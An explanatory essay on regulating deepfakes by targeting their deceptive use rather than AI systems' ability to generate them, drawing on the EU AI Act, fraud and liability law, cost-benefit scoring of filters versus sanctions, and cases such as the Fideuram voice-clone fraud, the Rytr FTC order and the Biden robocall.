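# Regulating deceptive use of AI-generated content instead of the ability to generate it

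## The difference between regulating generation and regulating deceptive use

Generative AI systems produce text, images, speech and video on request, and some of their output can pass for a record of a real event. A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, image or video that would falsely appear authentic, though statutes vary in their wording. The definition in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers an image, recording or video that resembles a real person, object, place or event and that someone would wrongly take for the truth (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the audience's expectations count. For example, a computer-made backdrop in a feature film is usually not a deepfake, because viewers don't take it for footage of a real place.

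Governments can try to limit the damage from deepfakes with two kinds of rule. A capability rule governs what an AI system may be able to produce or who may have access to it. A use rule governs what a person does with an output, such as passing it off as real or distributing it. A law requiring voice-cloning services to refuse any voice whose owner had not consented would be a capability rule. Italy's Law 132/2025 contains a fairly pure use rule. As summarised by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it makes it a crime to disseminate, without consent, images, video or audio made or altered with AI that can deceive people about their authenticity and that cause unjust harm. On that wording, someone who makes such a clip but never shares it does not commit this offence.

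Choosing between regulating generation and regulating deceptive use partly means choosing whom to burden, and even a single fraud can involve many parties who could bear that burden.

### The parties to one phone call

Suppose a fraudster wants a manufacturing company to send €400,000 to an account abroad. The company's finance director has given podcast interviews, so her voice is easy to find online. U.S. Bank says in its guidance on this kind of fraud that an advanced attacker may need as little as 3 to 10 seconds of high-quality audio, though twenty minutes gives a more convincing result. The fraudster uploads a clip to a voice-cloning service, types a script and rings a clerk in the accounts department. The clerk hears what sounds like the finance director asking for an urgent payment to a new supplier. The clerk makes the payment, and by evening the money has left the receiving account.

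Something close to this happened in 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, and then a call in the cloned voice of a senior partner at a law firm. The chairman told his finance department to pay, and it sent €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which led to the recovery of about €53 million. About €36 million is still missing. The figures come from two unnamed sources and do not quite add up. Unlike in the invented case, the finance department took its orders from its actual chairman, whom the fraudsters had already fooled, so a test for cloned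 voices at the department's end would have found nothing.

A legislature could regulate any party to the invented call. One is the developer, the company that trained the speech model. A rule for the developer would require it to test the model for misuse before release, leave out the ability to copy a voice from a short clip, or supply the model only to vetted customers.

The cloning website may belong to a different company, which the AI Act calls a provider. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. Under the Commission's guidance, the Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside the EU. Rules for providers might require them to get proof of the voice owner's consent, log who made each recording, or embed a hidden signal in the audio.

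The fraudster, who is the user, has a much simpler legal duty, already imposed by ordinary fraud law, not to impersonate people for money. The AI Act's nearest term for a user is "deployer", meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, for instance to make and publish a video. The term excludes personal, non-professional use, but the Commission treats an activity that regularly earns someone money as professional. On that reading, a career fraudster would presumably be a deployer and have a legal duty to disclose that the call is fake, although legislators are unlikely to have had fraudsters in mind.

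Users may also be far from their victims. In November 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges over an AI-assisted fraud on companies around the world (*Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). Authorities had arrested the three accused in Spain and the United Kingdom, and extradition requests were pending. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that prosecutors say the three impersonated executives and lawyers to steal the money.

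The call travelled over a phone network or perhaps a messaging app. When fraudsters rang an American woman, Sharon Brightwell, in July 2025 with a clone of her daughter's voice, the display showed her daughter's number, according to *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026). A rule for phone networks would require them to check whether callers are entitled to the numbers they display. Platforms, the services on which people post and share content, are more often required to remove content after a complaint, which does little about a live call because there is nothing to remove.

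A rule could also require the bank to check that the receiving account belongs to the named supplier, to hold unusual payments for a day, or to refund the customer. Fortune (2024) described a commercial service that checks who owns the account, which can catch a payment even after a deepfake video call has fooled an employee. The check works the same way however the employee was deceived. In a survey of more than 260 senior finance and treasury leaders by Trustpair, a company that sells fraud prevention, 50% named text messages among the fraudsters' methods and 11% named deepfakes. The figures date from early 2024, so the deepfake figure is probably out of date.

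The hypothetical fraud has two victims. The company lost money, and a rule for companies might require a second employee to approve large payments, or the clerk to call back on a known number. The finance director lost control over the use of her voice. Imposing a duty on her would make little sense, but the law could give her a right to sue.

The AI Act covers only some of the parties in a case like this one. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists six kinds of "operator" under the Act: providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. Phone networks and banks are not among them unless they supply or use AI themselves, so their duties here have to come from telecommunications and payments law.

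### Rules that are partly about each

Some rules regulate the generator to protect people who later encounter its output. The AI Act requires providers to ensure that synthetic content carries a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or signed metadata, showing that AI generated it. Under this duty, the cloning service can still copy the finance director's voice just as well as before. The mark helps only if someone checks for it, and the clerk on the telephone will not. The Act makes deployers responsible for labelling, which means giving a notice that people can see or hear, saying that AI generated or altered the content. The Commission is explicit that a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark to fulfil this duty.

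Bans on supplying a tool are harder to classify as rules on generation or on use. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned nudification tools, which turn a picture of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and it depends on whether the person depicted gave explicit consent (European Audiovisual Observatory, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). Providers can still sell image generators that have adequate safeguards against such pictures (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The ban is therefore a capability rule for suppliers and a use rule for customers, and it leaves most of an image generator's capabilities unrestricted.

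The table places the main laws by the actor they bind.

| Law | Whom it binds | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation law | The user who deceives | Use |
| Defamation law and rights over a person's likeness | Whoever publishes or exploits the fake | Use |
| Italy's 2025 deepfake offence | Whoever disseminates the fake | Use |
| US state laws on election deepfakes | Whoever distributes the fake; in some states, platforms | Use |
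| AI Act, marking duty | Provider | Mixed: applies to the generator, serves those downstream |
| AI Act, labelling duty | Deployer | Use |
| US Take It Down Act, on intimate images | Whoever publishes the image; platforms | Use |
| AI Act, nudification ban | Provider and user | Mixed: limits both supply and use |

### When the law acts and what it has to prove

Rules also differ in their timing. A regulator can enforce a marking duty or a sales ban before anyone is harmed. Liability comes afterwards, when a court punishes the wrongdoer or orders compensation, and lawmakers hope that this prospect deters others. Liability also needs a defendant worth pursuing. Lawyers call defendants judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages they owe or are beyond the court's reach.

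Whether a rule applies before or after harm does not determine whether it targets the generator or the user. The Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025) summarises a proposal by Bao Kham Chau and George He to hold the companies with the resources to build the models liable after the fact in most cases of misuse. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry blog, argues that liability should fall on people who intentionally or knowingly deceive, and not on the tools and services they used. Chau and He's proposal is not strictly a capability rule, since it forbids no ability, but a company facing liability might well remove the ability anyway.

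"Intentionally" and "knowingly" have different legal meanings. A defendant acts intentionally if they meant to bring the result about, as the fraudster meant to deceive the clerk. Knowledge is a lower standard. A platform that leaves a fake online after a credible complaint knows about it, even though it never set out to deceive anybody. Strict liability does not depend on what the defendant knew or intended, so the cloning service would have to pay for the company's loss even if it had no idea who its customer was. Other standards fall in between and depend on what the defendant should have expected. The AI Act, for example, refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which according to artificialintelligenceact.eu means use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Impersonation is a fairly obvious candidate for a voice cloner.

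The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false speech, and a law that singles out speech for its content usually faces strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Lies told to obtain money have long fallen outside that protection, so punishing someone for a faked phone call meant to get money raises no free-speech problem, while punishing someone for a fake video of a senator might. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that any compulsory watermarking or disclosure scheme would also have to survive First Amendment scrutiny, though not necessarily the strictest form.

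The other is Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. A social network that carries a user's deepfake can generally invoke it. The law is unsettled on whether the company whose model generated the deepfake can do the same. In a nonbinding remark at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute does not protect material an AI system generates itself.

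Open-weight models create a more practical difficulty. Anyone can download, run and alter these models without the developer's involvement. As Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) point out in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, people who modify such a model can remove the guardrails its developer built in. If the fraudster runs a voice model at home, there is no cloning website to check for consent or keep logs. A rule can still bind the developer, but only until the model is released. The fraud still passes through the phone network and the bank, as it did when the fraudster used a website.

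### Three harms

The word "deepfake" covers several kinds of harm. Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, sorts them into disinformation, demeaning content and the displacement of creative workers. To judge a rule against deception, it is more useful to ask who is harmed and whether the harm depends on anyone believing the fake. The audience may act on a falsehood, the person depicted may suffer a separate injury, and people may stop trusting genuine recordings. The call to the clerk can cause all three. The company loses its money, the finance director learns that a stranger used her voice to steal from her employer, and the clerk may hang up the next time the director calls with a real emergency.

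A rule against deception is designed to address the audience's loss. Enforcers can point to a false impression, whoever created it, and often a sum of money lost.

Regulating deceptive use only partly protects the person depicted. If a fake recording has a doctor admitting to malpractice, the doctor is harmed because listeners believe it, so a rule that stops the deception stops the harm. The harm from sexual deepfakes often doesn't depend on deception. Fisher and colleagues observe that they can be used to harass someone, and can do serious psychological and reputational damage, even when they are widely known to be fake. Their argument concerns what platforms should remove, but it also applies to statutes. An "AI-generated" label would satisfy a law against deception but do little for the woman depicted. Only a rule based on her consent or on the content of the image would address that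 harm.

Distrust of genuine recordings is the hardest of the three to address. Courts assume that audio and video evidence is more or less reliable. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that assumption to erode as synthetic media become indistinguishable from real recordings, and expects the law to need new ways to authenticate recordings and perhaps new presumptions about them. Many fakes together cause this erosion, and labelled ones probably contribute too, because they show people what the software can do. Punishing deceivers may slow the process a little by making deceptive fakes rarer. But a politician who dismisses a genuine recording as AI-made misleads the public without making or spreading a deepfake, so a deepfake statute does not apply.

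## When acting on use is enough: the general arguments and a way to test them

Suppose a comedian and a fraudster each use the same voice model to make a fake recording of a well-known banker recommending an investment. The recordings could be identical, but the comedian plays one at a comedy show and the fraudster sends the other to pensioners with a payment link. The main argument for regulating use is that most of what separates satire from fraud happens after the recording is made.

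### Waiting for the deception

In *The Deepfake Challenge*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Ball (2024) applies this argument to US state law. Ball distinguishes ex ante rules, which require developers, platforms and related firms to stop deceptive content from spreading, from post hoc laws, which make users liable for spreading it. Nearly every deepfake law that states had passed by October 2024 was post hoc, and Ball wants states to continue with that approach.

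Ball recommends making it an offence to distribute a digital replica of another person with malicious or deceptive intent. Making the replica would not be a crime, and there would be exceptions for satire, political speech and newsworthy events. A court trying such a case has evidence that no developer has in advance, such as the message that came with the recording and the bank transfer that followed. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, make a similar point about language models. Someone who asks how best to hack a network may be a criminal or a security professional looking for weaknesses, and the company that built the model often can't tell which. They therefore expect later interventions to be generally better targeted.

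A filter that acts when content is generated can only predict how the content will be used. When Anderljung and Hazell were writing, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They expected filters to become more precise, and a more precise filter would allow that harmless picture. But no filter can determine from a plausible recording of a banker what the user intends to do with it.

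Blocking too much also prevents legitimate uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a foreign-policy research institute, pointed to a British company that recreated John F. Kennedy's voice delivering the speech he was due to give the day he was assassinated. It also mentioned *Forrest Gump*, whose makers doctored footage of three presidents, and possible benefits for people with disabilities. Blocking a voice model from imitating any president would prevent both a fake presidential robocall and the Kennedy speech.

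Laws about tools are also hard to write because most tools do many things. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. Ball doubts that a court could identify the primary purpose of a general model. Many such models have filters against copying particular people, yet nearly all of them exist to produce content that could pass for human work. This objection is fair for general image or voice models but weak for a product that does only one thing. Even Anderljung and Hazell, who call capability restrictions blunt, think some capabilities shouldn't exist, and they give the nudification app DeepNude as one example.

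Ball also worries about mandates that nobody can carry out. California's AB 3211, a 2024 bill, would have required "difficult to remove" watermarks on all AI-generated content without defining the phrase. The State Assembly passed it unanimously and OpenAI supported it, but it never became law. Ball says its testing requirements would have been especially hard on open-source projects, some of which are maintained by a single graduate student. The Mercatus Center's summary, also titled *The Deepfake Challenge*, adds that impossible mandates create only the illusion of safety.

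Ball would still give platforms one duty, which is to act on a victim's request to remove a malicious deepfake within, say, ten business days. In return, they would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability. This is hard to reconcile with Ball's recommendation that states impose no fines or liability on platforms, because platforms that face no liability don't need a safe harbour.

The claim that post hoc laws are easier to enforce is more doubtful. Demonstrated harm shows that someone caused it, but enforcers still have to identify that person and then get hold of them.

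### Liability along the whole supply chain

That difficulty is central to the opposing case, which Miotti and Wasil (2024) make in *Combatting deepfakes* on behalf of the advocacy group Control AI. They describe a supply chain that starts with a few developers of powerful generative models, passes through the companies that offer the models or rent out computing power, and ends with billions of people who could make a deepfake. A law aimed at the start of the chain has to reach only a few firms.

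Miotti and Wasil give some examples of what happens otherwise. In January 2024, more than 100 deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, circulated on social media, some promoting an investment scam. Somebody spent over $15,000 advertising them on Facebook, where they may have reached 400,000 people. Miotti and Wasil knew of no legal action against the group responsible, even though others had caught it running a separate deepfake scam months earlier. In October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them, but they reportedly did not know which classmates were responsible.

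Miotti and Wasil would make it a crime to create or spread a deepfake, which they define as an AI-generated voice, image or video that is made without consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. Developers would be liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to stop their models from producing deepfakes. They would have to show that users can't easily get around those steps, and guarantee that their training data contained nothing illegal. Companies that provide models or computing power would have to monitor users and cut off those trying to make deepfakes. Miotti and Wasil compare this with banks' duty to know their customers. They also cite the precedent of satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that they are no use in weapons.

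The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes makes much the same demand. Its members include the National Organization for Women, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes*, written for the institute, Cumming (2024) cites polling in which 84% of respondents said that companies should be liable if people use their models to generate fake political content, and only 4% said they should not. This shows that the idea is popular, though not that it would work. Its supporters may also have different rules in mind. A Republican congressman whom Cumming quotes wanted developers to be liable "for the harms they cause", which sounds like strict liability, whereas Miotti and Wasil would exempt a developer who had taken reasonable care.

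Miotti and Wasil predict that under their policy, malicious users could get at deepfake technology only through an API, a connection to a model that stays on the provider's computers. They also point out, correctly, that nobody can withdraw deepfake software once people have downloaded it, so the prediction could come true only for future models, and only if developers stopped releasing capable open-weight ones. The demand for safeguards that users can't easily circumvent might amount to a ban on such releases, because anyone who has a model's parameters can retrain it. Miotti and Wasil answer objections about free speech, watermarks and existing law, but don't discuss the drawbacks of such a ban.

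Their answer on free speech is not entirely satisfying. They note that copyright and defamation law make room for parody and satire, and say that a deepfake law could do the same. It could, but a developer who fears a lawsuit would probably still block a good deal of parody. The developer has to decide what to block before the clip exists, whereas a judge can look at the finished clip and at how its maker used it.

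### Comparing what a rule stops with what it costs

Almost any rule will let some misuse through and obstruct some lawful use. Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to compare rules on both counts. They start from what they call the misuse chain, a sequence of points at which policymakers can intervene. A person first needs certain capabilities to do harm, the misuse then hurts people by some route, and others can respond afterwards.

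In the invented call to the accounts clerk, a consent check at the voice-cloning service and stricter rules on opening bank accounts would both act on capabilities, because the fraudster needs a cloned voice and an account. A bank that delayed the payment would mitigate the harm, and prosecuting the fraudster would be a response. Responses can also involve companies that did nothing wrong. For example, Anderljung and Hazell mention a US law that lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security.

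Some measures at the capability stage help only by making the later steps easier. A watermark, for instance, can help a platform recognise a synthetic image or help investigators trace it. Anderljung and Hazell favour such measures because they have little or no effect on lawful users.

To judge whether a measure is warranted, they multiply two ratios:

**Score = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio**

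Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% true positives ÷ % false positives) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

"Uses" here means lawful uses. True positives are misuses that the measure catches, and false positives are lawful uses that it catches. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of lawful use before anyone intervenes. The Targetedness Ratio compares the share of misuse that the measure catches with the share of lawful use that it catches. A higher score makes a stronger case for the measure. If the score is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than it destroys in lawful value, leaving aside what it costs to run.

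Anderljung and Hazell mistakenly invert this formula when they put it into words. They define the Targetedness Ratio as the percentage fall in use value divided by the percentage fall in harm, so a measure that affected only lawful users would score best. They surely meant the formula, since they go on to treat a high ratio as desirable.

An invented example illustrates the score. People use a voice-cloning service a million times a year. Of these uses, 10,000 are frauds that cost victims $200 each, and the other 990,000 are lawful and worth $1 each. Total harm is $2 million and total lawful value is $990,000, so the Value Ratio is about 2. The government is considering either a compulsory filter that would stop 60% of the frauds and 5% of the lawful uses, or a criminal sanction that would deter 10% of the frauds and 0.1% of the lawful uses. Each measure completely stops the uses it affects,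 so the ratio of average effects is 1.

| | Filter | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Lawful uses stopped | 49,500 | 990 |
| Harm prevented | $1,200,000 | $200,000 |
| Lawful value lost | $49,500 | $990 |
| Score | about 24 | about 202 |
| Net gain | about $1.15 million | about $0.2 million |

The sanction scores more than eight times as high as the filter, yet the filter does almost six times as much good. The rankings differ because the score simplifies to the harm prevented per dollar of lawful value lost, while the net gain is a total. The sanction scores well because it costs lawful users so little, but it fails to prevent 9,000 frauds. The filter would prevent another $1 million of harm and cost lawful users only about $48,500 more.

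A government that could have only one of these measures should therefore choose the one with the larger net gain. The score is more useful as a margin for error. A score of 24 means the filter would still do more good than harm if lawful uses were worth up to 24 times the assumed dollar, and nobody can estimate the value of a lawful use with much confidence. At $30 a use, the filter would do more harm than good, while the sanction would still be worth having. The filter also stops about eight lawful uses for every fraud. Anderljung and Hazell expect image filters, too, to produce many more false positives than true ones. The filter assessed here has a net benefit only because one fraud does 200 times as much damage as a lawful use does good.

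The example leaves out switching between models, running costs and the option of adopting both measures. If half the blocked fraudsters switched to an open-weight model, the filter would prevent $600,000 of harm and its net gain would fall to about $550,000. Without any switching, the filter would still lose its lead if it cost about $950,000 a year more to run than the sanction. If a government adopted both, and the sanction worked equally well on the people who got past the filter, the gain would be about $1.23 million, not much more than from the filter alone.

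Real estimates of these quantities are scarce, and Anderljung and Hazell themselves call for more research on them. In the meantime they suggest three conditions that make it more likely that restricting a capability is warranted:

- Interventions at later stages don't work well enough.
- The harm from misuse is large, either compared with the benefits of lawful use or in absolute terms.
- The restriction has little effect on lawful use.

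Nuclear weapons are the paper's example of failure at the later stages. They are difficult to defend against and dangerous to retaliate against, so states try to stop them from spreading. The paper also considers restrictions warranted for drug-discovery software that can design toxins. It is less certain about spear phishing, the use of fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. A model can hardly distinguish such a message from a marketing email, and the most effective remedy may be better screening of incoming messages, whether or not AI wrote them.

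### When the threat of punishment works

Use rules depend heavily on deterrence. A calculating offender will hold back only if the chance of punishment multiplied by its size exceeds the gain. The fraudster in the invented call stood to gain €400,000. If the chance of punishment is 2%, the punishment has to be worse than losing €20 million, and almost no fraudster has that much to lose. Suppose this one has €100,000 in savings. A court could then take at most €500,000, including the stolen money, and a 2% chance of losing that is an expected loss of only €10,000. Taking the money would deter this person only if the chance of punishment were above 80%.

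*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives a similar rule for compensation. If an injurer is liable for only some of the harm they cause, perhaps because victims can't identify them, damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of liability, so that the injurer pays for the full harm on average. This fails if the injurer can't afford the larger sum, which is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell's remedies include criminal liability, safety regulation and liability for someone who has some control over the injurer. Prison doesn't depend on the injurer having money, but it still requires an arrest, and a longer sentence makes little difference to someone whom the police can't identify or a foreign government won't hand over.

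An earlier article, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and prior regulation. Liability does better when private parties know more about the risk than the regulator does, when they can pay for the harm, and when they are likely to be sued. The fourth consideration is administrative cost. Estimates that Shavell cites suggest that the liability system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim, but it spends this money only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator often has to spend money whether or not harm occurs.

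The fraudster on the phone is unlikely to be sued or to be able to pay damages. A large AI developer is a much better defendant because it has assets and an address, and it probably knows its own model better than any regulator does. Shavell's considerations therefore give some support to Miotti and Wasil's choice of negligence liability for developers. They support it less when the developer is a volunteer with no money who releases an open-weight model. They also don't settle whether a developer should be responsible at all for what a stranger does with its model.

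If the developer is responsible, the standard of liability matters. In Shavell's basic model, a company spends *x* on care, and an accident that causes harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimises the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the company pays *h* whenever an accident happens, so it faces the same total cost and chooses the best level of care. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require, and it also chooses the best level of care if the courts have set the standard correctly. But under negligence a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity.

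For a voice-cloning service, this suggests that a negligence rule would produce decent safeguards but too many clones. Strict liability would correct the excess but might easily reduce cloning too much. The service would pay for every fraud while collecting only part of the value its lawful customers get, so it might shut down even if it did more good than harm.

Shavell (1984) argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both together is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulation goes wrong because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability goes wrong because some injurers aren't sued or can't pay.

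### Choosing gatekeepers

Another party can be made liable when wrongdoers are judgment-proof. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that online platforms often should be. Wrongdoers can in theory usually prevent the harm most easily, by not causing it, but many of them online are anonymous or judgment-proof. Platforms have some incentive to protect their own users, who might otherwise leave, but much less to protect bystanders such as Taylor Swift, whom sexual deepfakes would have harmed even if she had never used social media. Spier and Van Loo think the case for platform liability is strongest for such victims. They accept that liability can chill useful services, but think this should affect the level of damages and the choice between fault-based and strict liability, rather than rule liability out.

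*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) offers a more general test for involving third parties. Gatekeeper liability falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The classic case is an accountant, who can refuse to sign off a client's false accounts. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies the idea to the internet and sets out Kraakman's four criteria: there is serious misconduct that practicable penalties can't deter; the gatekeepers lack sufficient incentives of their own to stop it; they can stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has; and the law can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also takes account of the costs to innocent third parties.

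The phone fraud seems to satisfy the criterion about penalties, at least if the fraudster is abroad. The possible gatekeepers differ most in how reliably they could stop it. A fraudster whom one cloning service turns away can try another or run an open-weight model at home. Doing without an account to receive the money is harder, so the bank's check on the account holder's name is more reliable. The check is also a fairly small burden. If banks held every unusual payment for a day, they would stop more fraud but inconvenience many honest customers, the kind of burden on third parties that Kraakman has in mind.

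A cloning service can still have some duties. Kraakman distinguishes bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who monitor their clients closely over a long relationship. A service that asks for proof of the voice owner's consent is acting as a bouncer, at modest cost. It would have to chaperone thousands of strangers to work out from their scripts which of them are planning a fraud. Even an unreliable check may be worth having against casual offenders. The boys at the New Jersey school, for example, might not have looked for another tool if the first one had blocked them.

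Zittrain expected regulators to turn to software authors once the intermediaries they had relied on disappeared. Some peer-to-peer file-sharing programs already worked without any central service that a court could shut down. The file-sharing company Grokster had lost in the US Supreme Court the year before, but the ruling had no practical effect on how that kind of software was distributed or used. A court could likewise bankrupt the developer of an open-weight voice model without removing the copies already on people's computers.

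## Fraud and impersonation law

Fraud law is the oldest rule against deceptive use and the one that depends least on technology. It applies to whoever tells the lie, whether they used a commercial voice-cloning website or ran a voice model at home.

### What a claimant or prosecutor has to prove

To win damages for fraud in a US court, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the claimant to act on it. The claimant also generally has to show that they justifiably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Deceit, the equivalent in English law, has much the same definition.

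The invented call to the accounts clerk meets every element of fraud. The caller claimed to be the finance director, knew this was untrue and wanted a payment. The clerk believed the claim, and the company lost €400,000. A skilled mimic or someone who sent a forged email would have committed the same fraud without a voice model, so legislators don't need to define a deepfake or keep the definition up to date.

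Criminal law covers more cases than civil fraud does, because a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the lie worked. The table compares civil fraud with the main US federal offence and its nearest British equivalent.

| | US civil fraud | US wire fraud | UK Fraud Act 2006, false representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A false statement of a material fact | A scheme to obtain money or property by material falsehoods, using an interstate or international wire communication | An untrue or misleading representation, in any medium |
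| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent that the victim rely on it | Intent to defraud | Dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading, and intent to make a gain or cause a loss |
| Reliance needed? | Yes | No | No |
| Loss needed? | Yes | No | No |
| Usual consequence | Damages | Up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank | Up to 10 years in prison |

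If the clerk had become suspicious and hung up, the company would have had no claim for damages. The caller would still have committed the British offence and, if the call crossed a state or national border, the American one. The British Act also expressly covers representations made to machines, such as a cloned voice played to a bank's automated identity check. Both offences concern money and property, so they usually don't cover someone who clones a voice to embarrass its owner or sway an election.

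Freshfields' *FTC and DOJ Crack Down on Deepfake Fraud May Indicate Future Liability* (2024) reports that in February 2024 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors to seek longer sentences for offenders who had misused AI.

The law firm also describes a deepfake fraud in Hong Kong, where an employee of a multinational company sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues he knew. According to the police, everyone else on the call was fake. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. Faking a whole meeting was new, but fraudsters had already been pretending that a senior colleague wanted a payment made. Existing offences covered the fraud, though prosecutors still needed someone to charge.

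### Suppliers of tools

Fraud law also covers some of the people who equip fraudsters. Section 7 of the Fraud Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer an article, either knowing that it is "designed or adapted" for fraud or intending it to help someone commit fraud. Articles include software and data. The offence applies even if nobody uses the article, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Someone who sold scammers a set of cloned bank-helpline voices would be guilty, but an ordinary voice-cloning company probably would not be, even if it knew generally that some of its customers were fraudsters.

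US federal law punishes people who aid and abet a crime as if they had committed it themselves. Freshfields expects that prosecutors who charged an AI platform on this basis would have to prove a concrete link between the platform and the offence. They would probably also need evidence that the platform knew about the offence or deliberately avoided finding out (wilful blindness). The Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of civil liability in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering their ordinary services to everyone, including the group responsible.

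The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can bring civil cases against unfair or deceptive business practices. Courts have long accepted that these include giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. In February 2024 the agency adopted a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies. It also proposed extending liability to anyone who supplied goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that customers would use them for unlawful impersonation. Under that proposal, a cloning service that ignored obvious warning signs could be liable without knowing about any particular fraud.

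The FTC soon applied its theory to a general writing tool. In September 2024, it published a complaint against Rytr, a small company that sold subscriptions to an AI service for drafting many kinds of text, including customer reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency said that users could get genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input and that some had generated tens of thousands. It concluded that the review feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews, and accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive and of engaging in an unfair practice.

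Rytr settled, and the FTC approved the final order in December 2024 over the dissents of two Republican commissioners. The order banned the company from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials but allowed it to keep the rest of its writing tool. The agency had in effect used a law about deception to restrict what a tool could generate.

A year later it changed its mind. One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, had become chairman, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told the agency to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr reversal was the first FTC action under that plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which suppliers may be liable:

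- They give sellers deceptive marketing material.
- They supply something inherently deceptive.
- They know, or have reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive.

The agency now found that its complaint against Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr had not written any deceptive marketing itself. An honest customer could use the tool to draft a review and then edit it. The complaint had not alleged that anyone had published a false review made with Rytr, or that the company knew of one. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers.

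The lack of evidence about published reviews is a strong objection, but the comparison with pencils is weaker. A pencil maker can't see what its customers write, whereas Rytr's records showed that some of its customers generated reviews in bulk. People who generate tens of thousands of reviews are presumably not describing their own purchases. If investigators had traced some of those reviews to a shopping site, they might have had a good case that Rytr had reason to know they were fake. They could then have asked for a narrower remedy than a ban, such as a limit on bulk use.

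The reversal is also a weak precedent. Rytr consented to it, so nobody argued against it. No court ruled on the theory, and a future Commission could revive that theory.

A standard based on knowledge gives suppliers a reason to cut off customers once complaints arrive. It may also discourage them from looking for misuse, although the rule on wilful blindness limits how much they can safely ignore.

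### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for the November election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted to organising the calls. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording and claimed to be warning the public about AI (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

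Kramer was after votes rather than money, so the authorities relied on telephone and election law instead of ordinary fraud law. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That law bars most calls with artificial or recorded voices unless the recipient has consented. The ruling therefore restricts the use of AI-generated voices in calls without restricting voice cloning itself.

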